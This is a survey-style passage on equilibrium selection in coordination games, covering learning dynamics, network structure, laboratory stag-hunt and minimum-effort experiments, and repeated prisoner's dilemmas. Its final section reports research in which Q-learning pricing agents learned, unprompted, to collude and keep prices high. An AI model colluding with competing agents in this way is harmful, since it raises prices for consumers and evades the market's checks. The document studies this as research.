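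More is known about the speed of log-linear learning. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds its convergence time in general potential games. But "efficient" in the paper means having the highest potential, and in the running game the equilibrium with the highest potential is (hare, hare). If all agents receive the same reward, that reward is itself a potential function, so the equilibrium with the highest potential also gives the highest reward.

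### What one agent can do to the rest

Theorems about rules that maximise total payoff usually assume that every agent follows the same rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine Marden, Young and Pao's rule when one agent doesn't follow it. If that agent acts at random, the other agents' payoffs keep changing, and in the long run those agents are all discontent and never settle.

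A predictable agent can also prevent mutual cooperation. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, one player always cooperates and the other follows the rule. The learner earns 0.5 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, and because nothing it does changes its partner's behaviour, it learns to defect. In a stag hunt, a partner who always hunts stag doesn't cause this problem, because hunting stag is then the learner's best choice too.

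No other completely uncoupled rule avoids the problem in every interdependent game. Shah and Marden prove this with three players, one of whom never changes its action. The first player's payoffs then no longer depend on the second's action. They change only the second player's payoffs, and this changes which action the first player should take for the group. The first player sees the same payoffs before and after the change, so it cannot tell which action is better for the group.

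An agent may also depart from the rule deliberately. In Shah and Marden's version, agents become content with probability ε^(b(1 − u)), so a higher b makes an agent harder to satisfy. If one agent's b is twice everyone else's, the group ends up maximising a total in which that agent's payoff counts double. The agent can secure the outcome that is best for itself by switching to a different rule altogether.

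Shah and Marden prove that for every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff, there is an interdependent game in which at least one player gains by switching to another rule. A developer who controls all the agents can give them the same rule, but agents from different developers may have a reason to abandon it.

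## How long does selection take, and does it matter who meets whom?

Counting mistakes shows where a population spends most of its time in the long run, but getting there may take longer than any training run. When everyone interacts with everyone, the number of hunters who must make mistakes at the same time to leave an equilibrium grows with the population. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) repeats an example from Kandori, Mailath and Rob, who recognized this problem. Even if a better keyboard layout than QWERTY exists, so many people use QWERTY that independent mistakes will not replace it in any reasonable time.

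In the running example, a group of ten hunters stops hunting stag when three of them err in the same round. A group of 100 stops when 26 err, since 25 mistakes only produce a tie. The table gives the average number of rounds before this happens.

| Mistake rate ε | 10 hunters | 100 hunters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 240,000 |
| 0.01 | 8,800 | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Hare is the only stochastically stable equilibrium for both populations. But at a mistake rate of 0.01, a hundred hunters who start at stag will in practice never leave it.

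### Hunters on a ring

Ellison answered this objection in 1993 by changing who meets whom. Suppose the hunters stand in a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. A hunter with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour earns 2 on average from stag and 3 from hare, so one hare neighbour is enough to make hare the best response.

1. Everyone hunts stag until two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake.
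2. Each of these two now has a hare neighbour, so both keep hunting hare. The stag hunters on either side of the pair also have a hare neighbour, so they switch.
3. The block now has four hare hunters, and the same thing happens at both of its ends. It grows by two hunters a round until it covers the ring.

With 100 hunters and a mistake rate of 0.01, two neighbours make a mistake in the same round about once in 100 rounds, and hare then takes another 49 rounds to spread to everyone. If hunters reconsider at different times, a single mistake is often enough to start the spread, because a neighbour may switch to hare before the mistaken hunter switches back. A larger ring doesn't take longer to reach a hare majority, because mistakes start blocks of hare hunters in more places.

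Stag cannot spread in this way. The hunters leave all-hare only if mistakes break up every adjacent pair of hare hunters, which takes at least 50 mistakes among 100 hunters. Weidenholzer reports that Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi used this imbalance to answer Bergin and Lipman. When all ten hunters met each other, stag became the long-run outcome if mistakes at stag had probability ε^a with a above 8/3. In the ring of 100, a would have to be at least 50.

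The ring also makes the prediction robust to irrelevant actions. Kim and Wong showed that when everyone meets everyone, adding an action that nobody should ever choose can reverse the long-run outcome. For example, suppose hunters can also scare the game, and always lose 40 by doing so. Against such a hunter, hunting hare loses 30 and hunting stag earns 0. If one of ten hare hunters scares the game by mistake, hare's average payoff falls below zero and all ten switch to stag. One mistake is now enough to move the group from hare to stag, but moving it back still takes three. In a large ring, the same mistake affects only the hunters nearby, and they soon return to hare.

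With three useful actions, a ring can select a different equilibrium than a fully mixed population does. In Young's three-action game, rare mistakes select B when everyone meets everyone, although C has the higher payoff. On a ring, a player with one B neighbour and one C neighbour earns 6.5 from C and 6 from B. A single C player can therefore make C spread through a population of B players, and C becomes the long-run outcome.

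### Which networks are fast?

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, extend the comparison to other networks. Their agents reconsider at random times, using logit choice. To find out how long a population takes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, they imagine the agents switching to it one at a time, in the easiest order, and measure the barrier the population must cross.

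In the running game, the height at each point along the way is the number of links between hare hunters and stag hunters, minus half the number of neighbours each hare hunter has, summed over all hare hunters. On a ring, a block of hare hunters always has two links to stag hunters, and each hare hunter subtracts 1. The height is therefore 1 after the first switch, 0 after the second and negative from then on, whatever the size of the ring. If everyone is linked to everyone, the height peaks at 7.5 for 10 hunters and at 637.5 for 100. Some of this increase comes from adding up payoffs over more partners, but the peak still rises from 0.8 to 6.4 when divided by the number of partners. As noise vanishes, the waiting time grows exponentially with the peak.

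Montanari and Saberi prove that the peak stays bounded in grids and other networks whose links are all short. On a grid, a large enough block of hare hunters has a short border for its size, and one mistake at its edge can lead a whole new row to switch. In a random network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the peak grows in proportion to the population if the bias towards the risk-dominant action is not too strong. In the running game, this happens when everyone has at least five neighbours. The peak also grows this way in small-world networks, which add random links to a grid, if enough of those links are long and the bias is small. If most of the added links are short, the risk-dominant action can take over nearly everywhere but still be delayed by small, tightly connected groups.

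The number of neighbours therefore matters less than where they are. Hare hunting spreads slowly in a random network because almost any group of hare hunters has many links to stag hunters outside it, and a hunter with many neighbours switches only after several of them have. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest in well-connected networks, since one infected contact can be enough.

### When choice is noisy enough

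As noise vanishes, even the first mistake becomes extremely rare, so waits can be very long on the fast networks too. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) instead keep the noise fixed and return to populations in which everyone meets everyone. With logit choice, the wait grows exponentially with the population if noise is below a critical level, but has an upper bound that doesn't depend on population size if noise is above that level.

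In the running game, the critical level is a sensitivity of 3.59, where the mostly-stag rest point disappeared in the earlier analysis of logit choice. At this sensitivity, a hunter surrounded by stag hunters chooses hare 2.7% of the time. If hunters err more often than that, average behaviour drifts to hare even without an unlikely run of mistakes. At an error rate of 5%, the equation for average behaviour gives a hare majority after about five revisions per hunter. If mistakes were equally likely in every situation, the critical rate would be 25%.

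Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, studied the expected wait until half the population has switched to the risk-dominant equilibrium, counting agents with more links more heavily. Their bound on this wait depends on the gain, which is how much more an agent loses by deviating alone from the risk-dominant equilibrium than from the other one, as a proportion of the smaller loss. If the gain is above 0.83 and agents initially err at least 5% of the time, the wait is bounded for every finite network in which each agent has at least one neighbour. In the running game, the gain is (3 − 1)/1 = 2, so with a 5% error rate the expected wait is at most 55 revisions per agent.

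The proof shows that as long as fewer than half of the agents have switched, the expected share of switchers rises with each revision, wherever they are in the network. This is compatible with the exponential waits on random networks, which arise as noise goes to zero. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends the bound to directed networks and to several competing new options.

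In the running game, fast selection hurts hunters who start at stag, because it moves them to hare sooner. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, stag would be risk-dominant with the same gain of 2, and the same figures would describe how quickly hunters move from hare to stag.

### Moving away and choosing partners

Hare spreads around the ring because a stag hunter cannot avoid a neighbour who hunts hare. In a model by Ely that Weidenholzer describes, agents choose between two islands as well as two actions, and meet only others on the same island. Suppose everyone is on one island hunting hare, and one hunter mistakenly moves to the empty island and chooses stag. The others can now earn 4 instead of 3 by following, so they all do. One mistake is enough to reach stag, while leaving it takes mistakes by about a quarter of the population. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is therefore the long-run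 outcome.

This depends on the better island having room. Anwar limited how many agents each island can hold. With the running game's payoffs and 100 hunters, stag hunting survives on one island if each can hold more than 75. That island fills up, and those left on the other hunt hare. If the limit is below 75, everyone on both islands hunts hare in the long run.

Choosing partners can have a similar effect if links are costly. In Weidenholzer's version of a model by Goyal and Vega-Redondo, agents pay for each link they form and earn the total from those links. At a cost of 2 per link, a hare hunter nets 1 from every partner. A stag hunter nets 2 from each partner who hunts stag and forms no links with hare hunters. Stag then becomes the better choice once half the population plays it, rather than three-quarters. In the long run, agents settle on stag if links cost between 2 and 3, and on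 hare if they cost less than 2.

Links that barely reduce an agent's payoff don't favour stag when agents earn the total from all their partners, because they then want as many partners as possible, including bad ones. Ely's agents care about their average payoff, so they prefer a few good partners to many poor ones. Staudigl and Weidenholzer found that limiting how many links each agent can keep also favours stag, because agents must then choose partners carefully. But when Jackson and Watts had agents choose links and actions separately, both equilibria remained long-run outcomes if links greatly reduced payoffs.

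Even on a fixed ring, stag can spread if hunters copy the highest earner they can see. In a block of three stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters, the middle one earns 4, but the outer two average only 2. A hare hunter next to the block has no reason to switch if it sees only its immediate neighbours. If it can see two places away, it copies the middle stag hunter, and the block grows by two hunters a round. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed more generally that payoff-dominant behaviour wins in large populations of such imitators when they see beyond the people they play with.

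### People on clustered and random networks

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, tested whether the shape of a network affects how people coordinate. In each of four sessions, 20 students played a stag hunt for 30 rounds on each of four networks, two clustered and two random. Everyone had five neighbours. In the clustered networks, players were in groups of five, and each player was linked to everyone else in their group and to one player in another group. The risky action was the best response if more than two-thirds of a player's neighbours chose it.

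The researchers picked payoffs that would make simulated best-responders behave differently on the two kinds of network. In simulations that started with 85% risky choices, the share seen in the laboratory, about 31% fewer players chose the risky action on the random network than on the clustered one. The students' choices did not differ significantly between the two networks, and most students on both chose the risky action.

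The students became gradually more likely to choose the risky action as more of their neighbours did, whereas best-responders would have switched sharply at two-thirds. They also tended to repeat their own last choice. When Antonioni and colleagues put this observed rule into the simulation, the difference between the networks disappeared there too. This shows that predictions about a network can fail because they assume the wrong learning rule. Networks may still matter in other conditions, since the experiment was small and play began well above the tipping point.

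Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* reports that Keser and colleagues found less efficient play on a ring than in a mixed group, as Ellison's model would suggest, but that Frey and colleagues found no effect in networks of six people.

### How to judge a training run

Stochastic stability is a better guide than basins to the outcome of a training run when the run is long compared with the wait to leave an equilibrium. For example, in runs of 1,000 rounds that start at stag with a mistake rate of 0.1, ten hunters who all meet each other leave stag after about 14 rounds on average, so stochastic stability is the better guide. A hundred such hunters have about a 0.4% chance of leaving during the run, so the outcome depends on which basin they start in. If the hundred hunters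 are arranged on a ring, they leave quickly, and stochastic stability is again the better guide.

If a run is about as long as the average wait, neither method gives a single answer. Ten hunters with a mistake rate of 0.01 take 8,800 rounds on average to leave stag. After that many rounds, about 63% of runs will have left stag and the rest will not have, even though the runs differ only in their random seeds.

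The relevant measure of time is the number of times agents revise their behaviour, which can be far smaller than the number of games they play. A policy-gradient learner that updates once per thousand games responds to the average of those games, so a few exploratory actions hardly affect it. Basins of attraction are then usually the better guide to which equilibrium the agents reach, provided they are the basins that exist when agents explore.

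Many training runs also reduce the exploration rate ε over time. For ten hunters, the chances of leaving stag and hare in a given round are roughly proportional to ε³ and ε⁸. If ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number, both chances shrink so fast that the hunters eventually stop switching, and they may settle on either equilibrium. If ε falls more slowly, in proportion to t^(−1/5), the sum of the chances over all rounds is infinite for leaving stag but finite for leaving hare. The hunters are then certain to settle on hare permanently, though this may take longer than the run lasts.

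A developer can test whether the result depends on initialisation by starting some runs at each equilibrium. It does if the runs stay where they started. If runs from both equilibria end up with the same mix of outcomes, the starting point no longer matters.

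## Which equilibrium do people reach in laboratory coordination games?

For the running game, some of the theories covered so far predict stag, others hare, and others whichever equilibrium the players start near. Economists have tested such predictions on paid volunteers, who typically choose at computers without talking, see the result and play again.

### The early failures

In 1992, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross reported on a stag hunt in which two stag hunters earned 1,000 points each, a lone stag hunter earned nothing and a hare hunter always earned 800. Stag was therefore the better choice only if the other player chose it with a probability above 80%. Each participant played every other participant only twice. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) report in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* that, without communication, the overwhelming majority of choices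 were hare.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a minimum-effort game, a group game in which each member pays for its own effort and all are rewarded by the lowest effort in the group. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

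Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another member chooses 1 earns $0.10. Every common effort level is a strict Nash equilibrium, and the one at 7 is payoff-dominant.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened in groups of 14 to 16 students. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing the lowest effort. When the experimenters then removed the cost of effort, 84% chose 7, the highest effort, immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. Once effort had a cost again, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

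Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note in their survey *When and Why?* that people in fixed pairs coordinated on the efficient outcome, while people who changed partners every round did not. Crawford observes that only people in fixed pairs seemed to make choices meant to influence what their partner did later.

People in larger groups also have to be more confident in each of the other members to choose a high number. Suppose a member thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses $0.60 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50%. A member with one partner therefore needs to be at least 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, while a member with 14 others who choose independently needs to be at least 95% sure of each of them.

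Van Huyck and colleagues later rewarded groups of nine according to their median effort, which one low choice usually cannot lower. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, report that the median stayed at its first-round level in all twelve sessions. This is strong evidence that starting points matter, although Goeree and Holt suspect that the steep penalty for being far from the median helped keep people there.

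Other researchers have reproduced the collapse in the minimum-effort game many times, with groups as small as six. But Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. For example, efforts were higher when Berninghaus and Ehrhart spread the same total earnings over more rounds, so that each attempt at a higher effort cost less. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin found that groups gradually raised their efforts when they could choose among 101 effort levels and had twice as many rounds.

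### Comparing different stag hunts

Experiments that use different payoffs are hard to compare, so Dal Bó and colleagues reduce every stag hunt to two numbers. They subtract the payoff at (hare, hare) from all payoffs, then divide by how much more each player earns at (stag, stag) than at (hare, hare). This makes the payoff 0 at (hare, hare) and 1 at (stag, stag). The two remaining numbers are the deviation losses used to determine risk dominance, Λ at (stag, stag) and λ at (hare, hare).

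Λ is 1 in both games, while λ is 3 in the running game and 4 in Cooper and colleagues' game. The width of stag's basin is Λ/(Λ + λ), the highest probability of hare at which stag is still a best response. It is 0.25 in the running game and 0.20 in Cooper and colleagues'.

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants and 18 treatments. In every treatment, players changed partners between rounds and could not talk before playing. In three of the experiments, a total of 110 participants played the running game. In the first round, 60% of them chose stag. This is below the tipping point of 75%, so best-responders would all have moved to hare. Yet 56% still chose stag in the eighth round, when the share in individual sessions ranged from none to all of the players.

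Other games with basins of the same width had quite different results. The table combines treatments that have the same Λ and λ.

| Λ | λ | Basin of stag | Participants | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 128 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 64 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 128 | 72% | 55% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 80 | 41% | 13% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 64 | 53% | 31% |
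| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 47% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 20 | 50% | 0% |

Hare was risk-dominant in all eight of these games, but in four of them most people chose stag in round 8. In the two games where stag was risk-dominant, at least 96% chose it by round 8. So in the earlier experiments, risk dominance seemed sufficient but not necessary for people to reach stag. The width of the basin was the better predictor, and once Dal Bó and colleagues account for it, whether stag is risk-dominant adds nothing to the prediction for round 8.

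Some of the remaining differences come from how often the same people met. Among games with a basin of 0.20, Dal Bó and colleagues find more stag hunting where a given pair could expect to meet more often. In one experiment, groups of eight played 75 rounds with random partners, so any two people met about eleven times. In three others, nobody met the same partner twice.

### Sixteen games at once

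Most of the earlier games had basins between 0.20 and 0.33, and the experiments also differed in their procedures. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 students played sixteen stag hunts simultaneously on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, two stag hunters earned 90 points each and two hare hunters earned 60 each. The games differed in the payoffs to a lone stag hunter and to a hare hunter whose partner chose stag. Each cell of the table gives the width of stag's basin and the share of participants who chose stag in the last round.

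| Payoff for hare against stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.20: 50% | 0.14: 21% | 0.11: 11% | 0.09: 9% |
| 65 | 0.56: 84% | 0.45: 36% | 0.38: 20% | 0.33: 10% |
| 45 | 0.69: 96% | 0.60: 80% | 0.53: 40% | 0.47: 19% |
| 25 | 0.76: 97% | 0.68: 96% | 0.62: 91% | 0.57: 57% |

Stag is risk-dominant in the eight games where its basin is above 0.50. A majority chose stag in seven of them and in none of the other eight, so risk dominance predicts the majority choice fairly well here. It predicts the behavior of a particular group much less reliably. In the game in the bottom right corner, where stag is risk-dominant, stag hunting rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

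Participants chose stag more often in games where its basin was wider, but this pattern held mostly among games where stag was risk-dominant. It was less consistent in the other games. Half of the participants chose stag in a game with a basin of 0.20, but only 19% did in a game with a basin of 0.47. A failed attempt at stag loses 20 points in the first game and 50 in the second, which suggests that people give this loss more weight than it has in the formula for the basin.

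People who choose hare seem to be responding to doubt about their partner rather than to a general dislike of gambles. Risk aversion could also favor hare, since it narrows stag's basin, so Dal Bó and colleagues tested its effect by paying another 70 students in lottery tickets. A student with 60 points had a 60% chance of winning $35. Because the chance of winning was proportional to points, even a risk-averse student should have tried to earn as many points as possible on average. These students behaved much like the others. The two groups differed significantly in three of the sixteen games in the first round and in none by the last.

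The sixteen-game screen changed behaviour. Dal Bó and colleagues had new participants play just one of the games, with a basin of either 0.60 or 0.38. Both groups chose stag far more often than people who saw the same game among fifteen others. With the basin of 0.38, stag choices rose to high levels with experience, even though hare was risk-dominant. Versions with five actions instead of two had similar results, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference.

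Neighbouring games on the screen may be part of the explanation. In the first round, people chose stag more often in a game if the games around it had wide basins. This fits Frydman and Nunnari's experiment, in which the range of games people faced affected how often they coordinated. It also means that a game's own payoffs are not enough to predict exactly what people will choose.

### When errors cost more

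Two games can have the same basins and still differ in how much an error costs. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) examined this difference, which they called the optimisation incentive. If a share p of the other players choose stag, the advantage of stag over hare in normalised payoffs is

Λp − λ(1 − p) = (Λ + λ) × (p − λ/(Λ + λ)).

The second factor depends only on the tipping point. The first measures how strongly the game rewards the better choice on either side of it. Battalio and colleagues used three games with a tipping point of 80%, in which Λ + λ was 0.45, 1 and 10. In all three, the share of stag hunters started below 80%, so hare was the best response. At the first-round shares in the earlier table, a player gave up about 0.02, 0.1 and 2.7 respectively by choosing stag instead. By the eighth of 75 rounds, 71%, 55% and 31% were choosing stag (the first figure includes a later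 experiment with equivalent payoffs).

Stronger incentives thus move people more quickly from where they started towards the equilibrium whose basin they are in. But the three groups already differed in the first round, before they had learned anything, so the speed of learning cannot explain all of the difference. The results can also be read another way, because the units measure an error relative to the gain from moving from hare to stag. The third game is therefore also one in which stag is barely better than hare.

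Goeree and Holt varied the cost of errors in a minimum-effort game for pairs. Each person chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own, in cents. When c is between 0 and 1, the best response is always to match the partner, so any common effort is a Nash equilibrium. Rules based on exact best response therefore predict the same behaviour for every c in that range.

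The effort cost c was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in the other three. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with random partners. Average effort began near the middle of the range at both costs, but in the last three rounds it was 159 when c was 1/4 and 126 when c was 3/4. All three low-cost sessions ended with higher average effort than any of the high-cost sessions, which would happen one time in 20 if the cost had no effect.

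The potential function, used earlier to find the long-run shares under log-linear learning, correctly predicts the direction of the change. For a group of n people, it is the lowest effort minus c times the sum of all efforts, so it equals e × (1 − nc) if everyone chooses the same effort e. For a pair, it is highest at the top effort when c is below 1/2 and at the bottom effort when c is above 1/2. The efforts people chose were less extreme, as a logit model also predicts. With the noise set to Goeree and Holt's estimate, people in the model are about four times as likely to choose an effort that earns ten cents more than another, and the predicted average efforts are 154 and 126.

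The formula also explains why group size matters so much. At c = 1/2, a pair is on the dividing line, and a group of three is on the side that favours low effort. Goeree and Holt confirmed that effort in groups of three fell when c was 1/2 and rose when c was 1/10. The original large groups also had a cost of 1/2 relative to the reward, which put nc at about seven.

The model does not explain the differences between sessions with the same cost. One high-cost session started low and ended at an average of 112, while another ended at 135. As in the stag hunts, a group's early choices continued to affect its later ones.

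### Are people's mistakes like those in the theory?

The results on stochastic stability depend on how agents depart from their learning rule, and two experiments measured these departures directly. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of choices in a network experiment were best responses to others' choices in the previous round. The other 4% were deviations, which subjects made less often when deviating cost them more, as logit choice assumes. The deviations also differed between individuals and showed signs of trial and error.

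In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) show that a few deviations can decide what a whole group does. They placed 20 people on a ring, each with four neighbours, and had them choose red or blue for 150 rounds. Participants earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own assigned colour. Each person shared an assigned colour with two of their four neighbours.

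If everybody starts with their assigned colour and never makes a mistake, the group stays divided. With a bonus of 1, however, two deviations can be enough to start a chain of best responses that ends with everyone on the same colour. All three groups with this bonus quickly agreed on one colour. With a bonus of 3, such a chain cannot start, and all three groups stayed divided. Best response with random mistakes predicted both outcomes, while best response alone predicted only the second.

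Mäs and Helbing estimate a logit sensitivity of 1.5. At that value, a person makes a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1 about 18% of the time and one that lowers it by 3 about 1% of the time. Some deviations looked deliberate, such as those of a participant who kept choosing the assigned colour although it earned them less.

Deliberate deviations were much more prominent in Lim and Neary's (2016) *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. In each of twelve sessions, 20 people played 200 rounds of a coordination game in which each player interacted with all the others. One group preferred everyone to choose a, and the other preferred everyone to choose b. About 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, but the deviations did not fit the standard models.

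- They came in runs. Someone who had just deviated did so again about half of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for someone who had just best-responded.
- They depended on the group. When a was the best response for everyone, members of the group that preferred b deviated in 18% to 35% of choices, and members of the other group in 1% to 7%.
- They became rarer over time.
- Over all sessions, people deviated less when the best response paid more, but the payoff of the deviation itself had no clear effect. Logit choice requires both payoffs to matter.

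Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome. This resembles Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that contented agents experiment less, which would favour stag in a stag hunt. Mäs and Nax found that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, which would favour hare instead. Lim and Neary's payoff result comes mainly from one of their three games, so it is too weak to settle the matter.

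Both experiments also encouraged people to best-respond to the last round. Mäs and Helbing told participants only what their neighbours had just chosen, and withheld the information needed to imitate successful players or plan ahead. Lim and Neary showed only the last round's results and, after the first ten rounds, limited each choice to ten seconds. The students in Antonioni and colleagues' network experiment, described earlier, followed best response less closely.

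### What a few hundred rounds can show

Lim and Neary point out that nobody can test stochastic stability directly, because it describes play that never ends. Their groups moved between equilibria 5 to 27 times per session, so groups can leave a strict equilibrium even within 200 rounds. The groups eventually settled on b in the first game and a in the other two, which is what the theory predicts if all mistakes are equally likely. The match could easily be a coincidence, since there were only three games and the mistakes were clearly not equally likely.

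In a stag hunt, a laboratory session could show a group moving from stag to hare, but it is probably far too short to show the group moving back. Suppose the ten hunters of the earlier sections all play each other and err independently at the rates in these experiments, 4% to 8%. They would leave stag after roughly 160 rounds at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. At the higher rate they would leave hare about once in 20 million rounds. A group that stayed at hare for the whole session would therefore be almost no evidence about whether hare is the long-run outcome. Mäs and Helbing could test the effect of mistakes because two deviations were enough to change the outcome on their ring.

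How people react to a deviation also affects which equilibrium they reach. Three mistakes move the ten hunters from stag to hare only because the other seven respond by switching. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though the other equilibrium was risk-dominant, and their reactions to deviations cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance. If stag hunters overlook a partner's occasional hare, the group is harder to move away from stag than counting mistakes would imply.

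## What happens when cooperation has to be sustained by repetition?

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is nothing to select. When the game is repeated, players can respond to each other's earlier moves, so a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. This can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so the players now face a selection problem like the one in the stag hunt.

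### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability d. (A player who values next round's payoff at a fraction d of this round's makes the same calculation.)

Compare two strategies. A player who cooperates until betrayed, a strategy known as grim trigger, starts by cooperating and defects forever once the other has defected. A player who always defects ignores the past. Two grim-trigger players expect a total of 3/(1 − d) each. A player who always defects against a grim-trigger player gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

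3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 0.5. The table gives one player's expected total for two values of d.

| | d = 0.55, other cooperates until betrayed | d = 0.55, other always defects | d = 0.75, other cooperates until betrayed | d = 0.75, other always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 6.67 | 1.22 | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 6.22 | 2.22 | 8 | 4 |

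Both games are stag hunts in which grim trigger corresponds to hunting stag. At d = 0.55, a player who switches strategy alone loses 0.44 at the cooperative equilibrium and 1 at the defecting one, so defection is risk-dominant. Cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 69% sure that the other will cooperate too. At d = 0.75, the losses are 4 and 1, so cooperation is risk-dominant and a player needs to be only 20% sure.

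In general, the confidence needed is (1 − d)/(3d − 1), which falls to one half at d = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but defection is risk-dominant. The running game's tipping point of 3/4 corresponds to a d of about 0.54.

The two thresholds differ because the equilibrium condition doesn't include the payoff for cooperating alone. If a lone cooperator lost 4 instead of getting 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium when d is at least 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only when d is above 0.78.

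This comparison ignores the infinitely many other strategies in a repeated game. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last action, leaves the table unchanged.

### What people do in repeated games

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners after every game. Players earned 25 points each when both defected, while a lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator earned 12. The experiment varied the chance that a game would continue after each round and the number of points for mutual cooperation. The table lists the six versions by how confident a player had to be that the other would cooperate.

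| Continuation probability | Points for mutual cooperation | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | never worthwhile | 10% |

The differences grew with experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in the early games to about 6% in later ones. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%, and where it was risk-dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%. But in three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, fewer students cooperated in the last game than in the first. Students cooperated more after meeting a partner who had started by cooperating, so a group's history also mattered.

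Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, 56% cooperated where cooperation was risk-dominant and 16% where it was not. They estimate that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 raises cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. This helps explain why early experiments, in which people played only one repeated game for each set of conditions, found little effect from repetition.

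Risk dominance alone does not guarantee cooperation. In two of the pooled games, the continuation probability was 7/8 and cooperation was risk-dominant. In one, cooperating was the better choice if a player was at least 5% sure that the partner would cooperate, and 86% of people cooperated. In the other, where the loss from cooperating alone was much larger, the threshold was 35%, and about a third cooperated. As in the one-shot stag hunts, the width of the basin mainly predicts behaviour among games where cooperation is already risk-dominant.

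These results count against theories that select the same outcome in every repeated game. For example, Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a model by Volij in which always defecting is the only stochastically stable strategy. The basin measure is also limited because it assumes that players cannot talk. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different threshold for players who can communicate first and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

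### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers can face the same game. Suppose two sellers each bring 3 or 4 units to market at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If both sell 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If both sell 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one sells 4 and the other 3, they earn 20 and 15. These profits are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above plus 15, so the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 still apply. Cooperation here is collusion, in which the sellers hold back supply to keep the price up.

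Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the best-known simulations of sellers that learn to set prices in 2020. According to Xu and Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Q-learning agents in those simulations that could condition their prices on past prices learned strategies resembling grim trigger and kept prices high. Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2020) found that Q-learners could also reach collusive equilibria when competitors took turns setting prices. Nobody had programmed the agents to collude, and they did not communicate.

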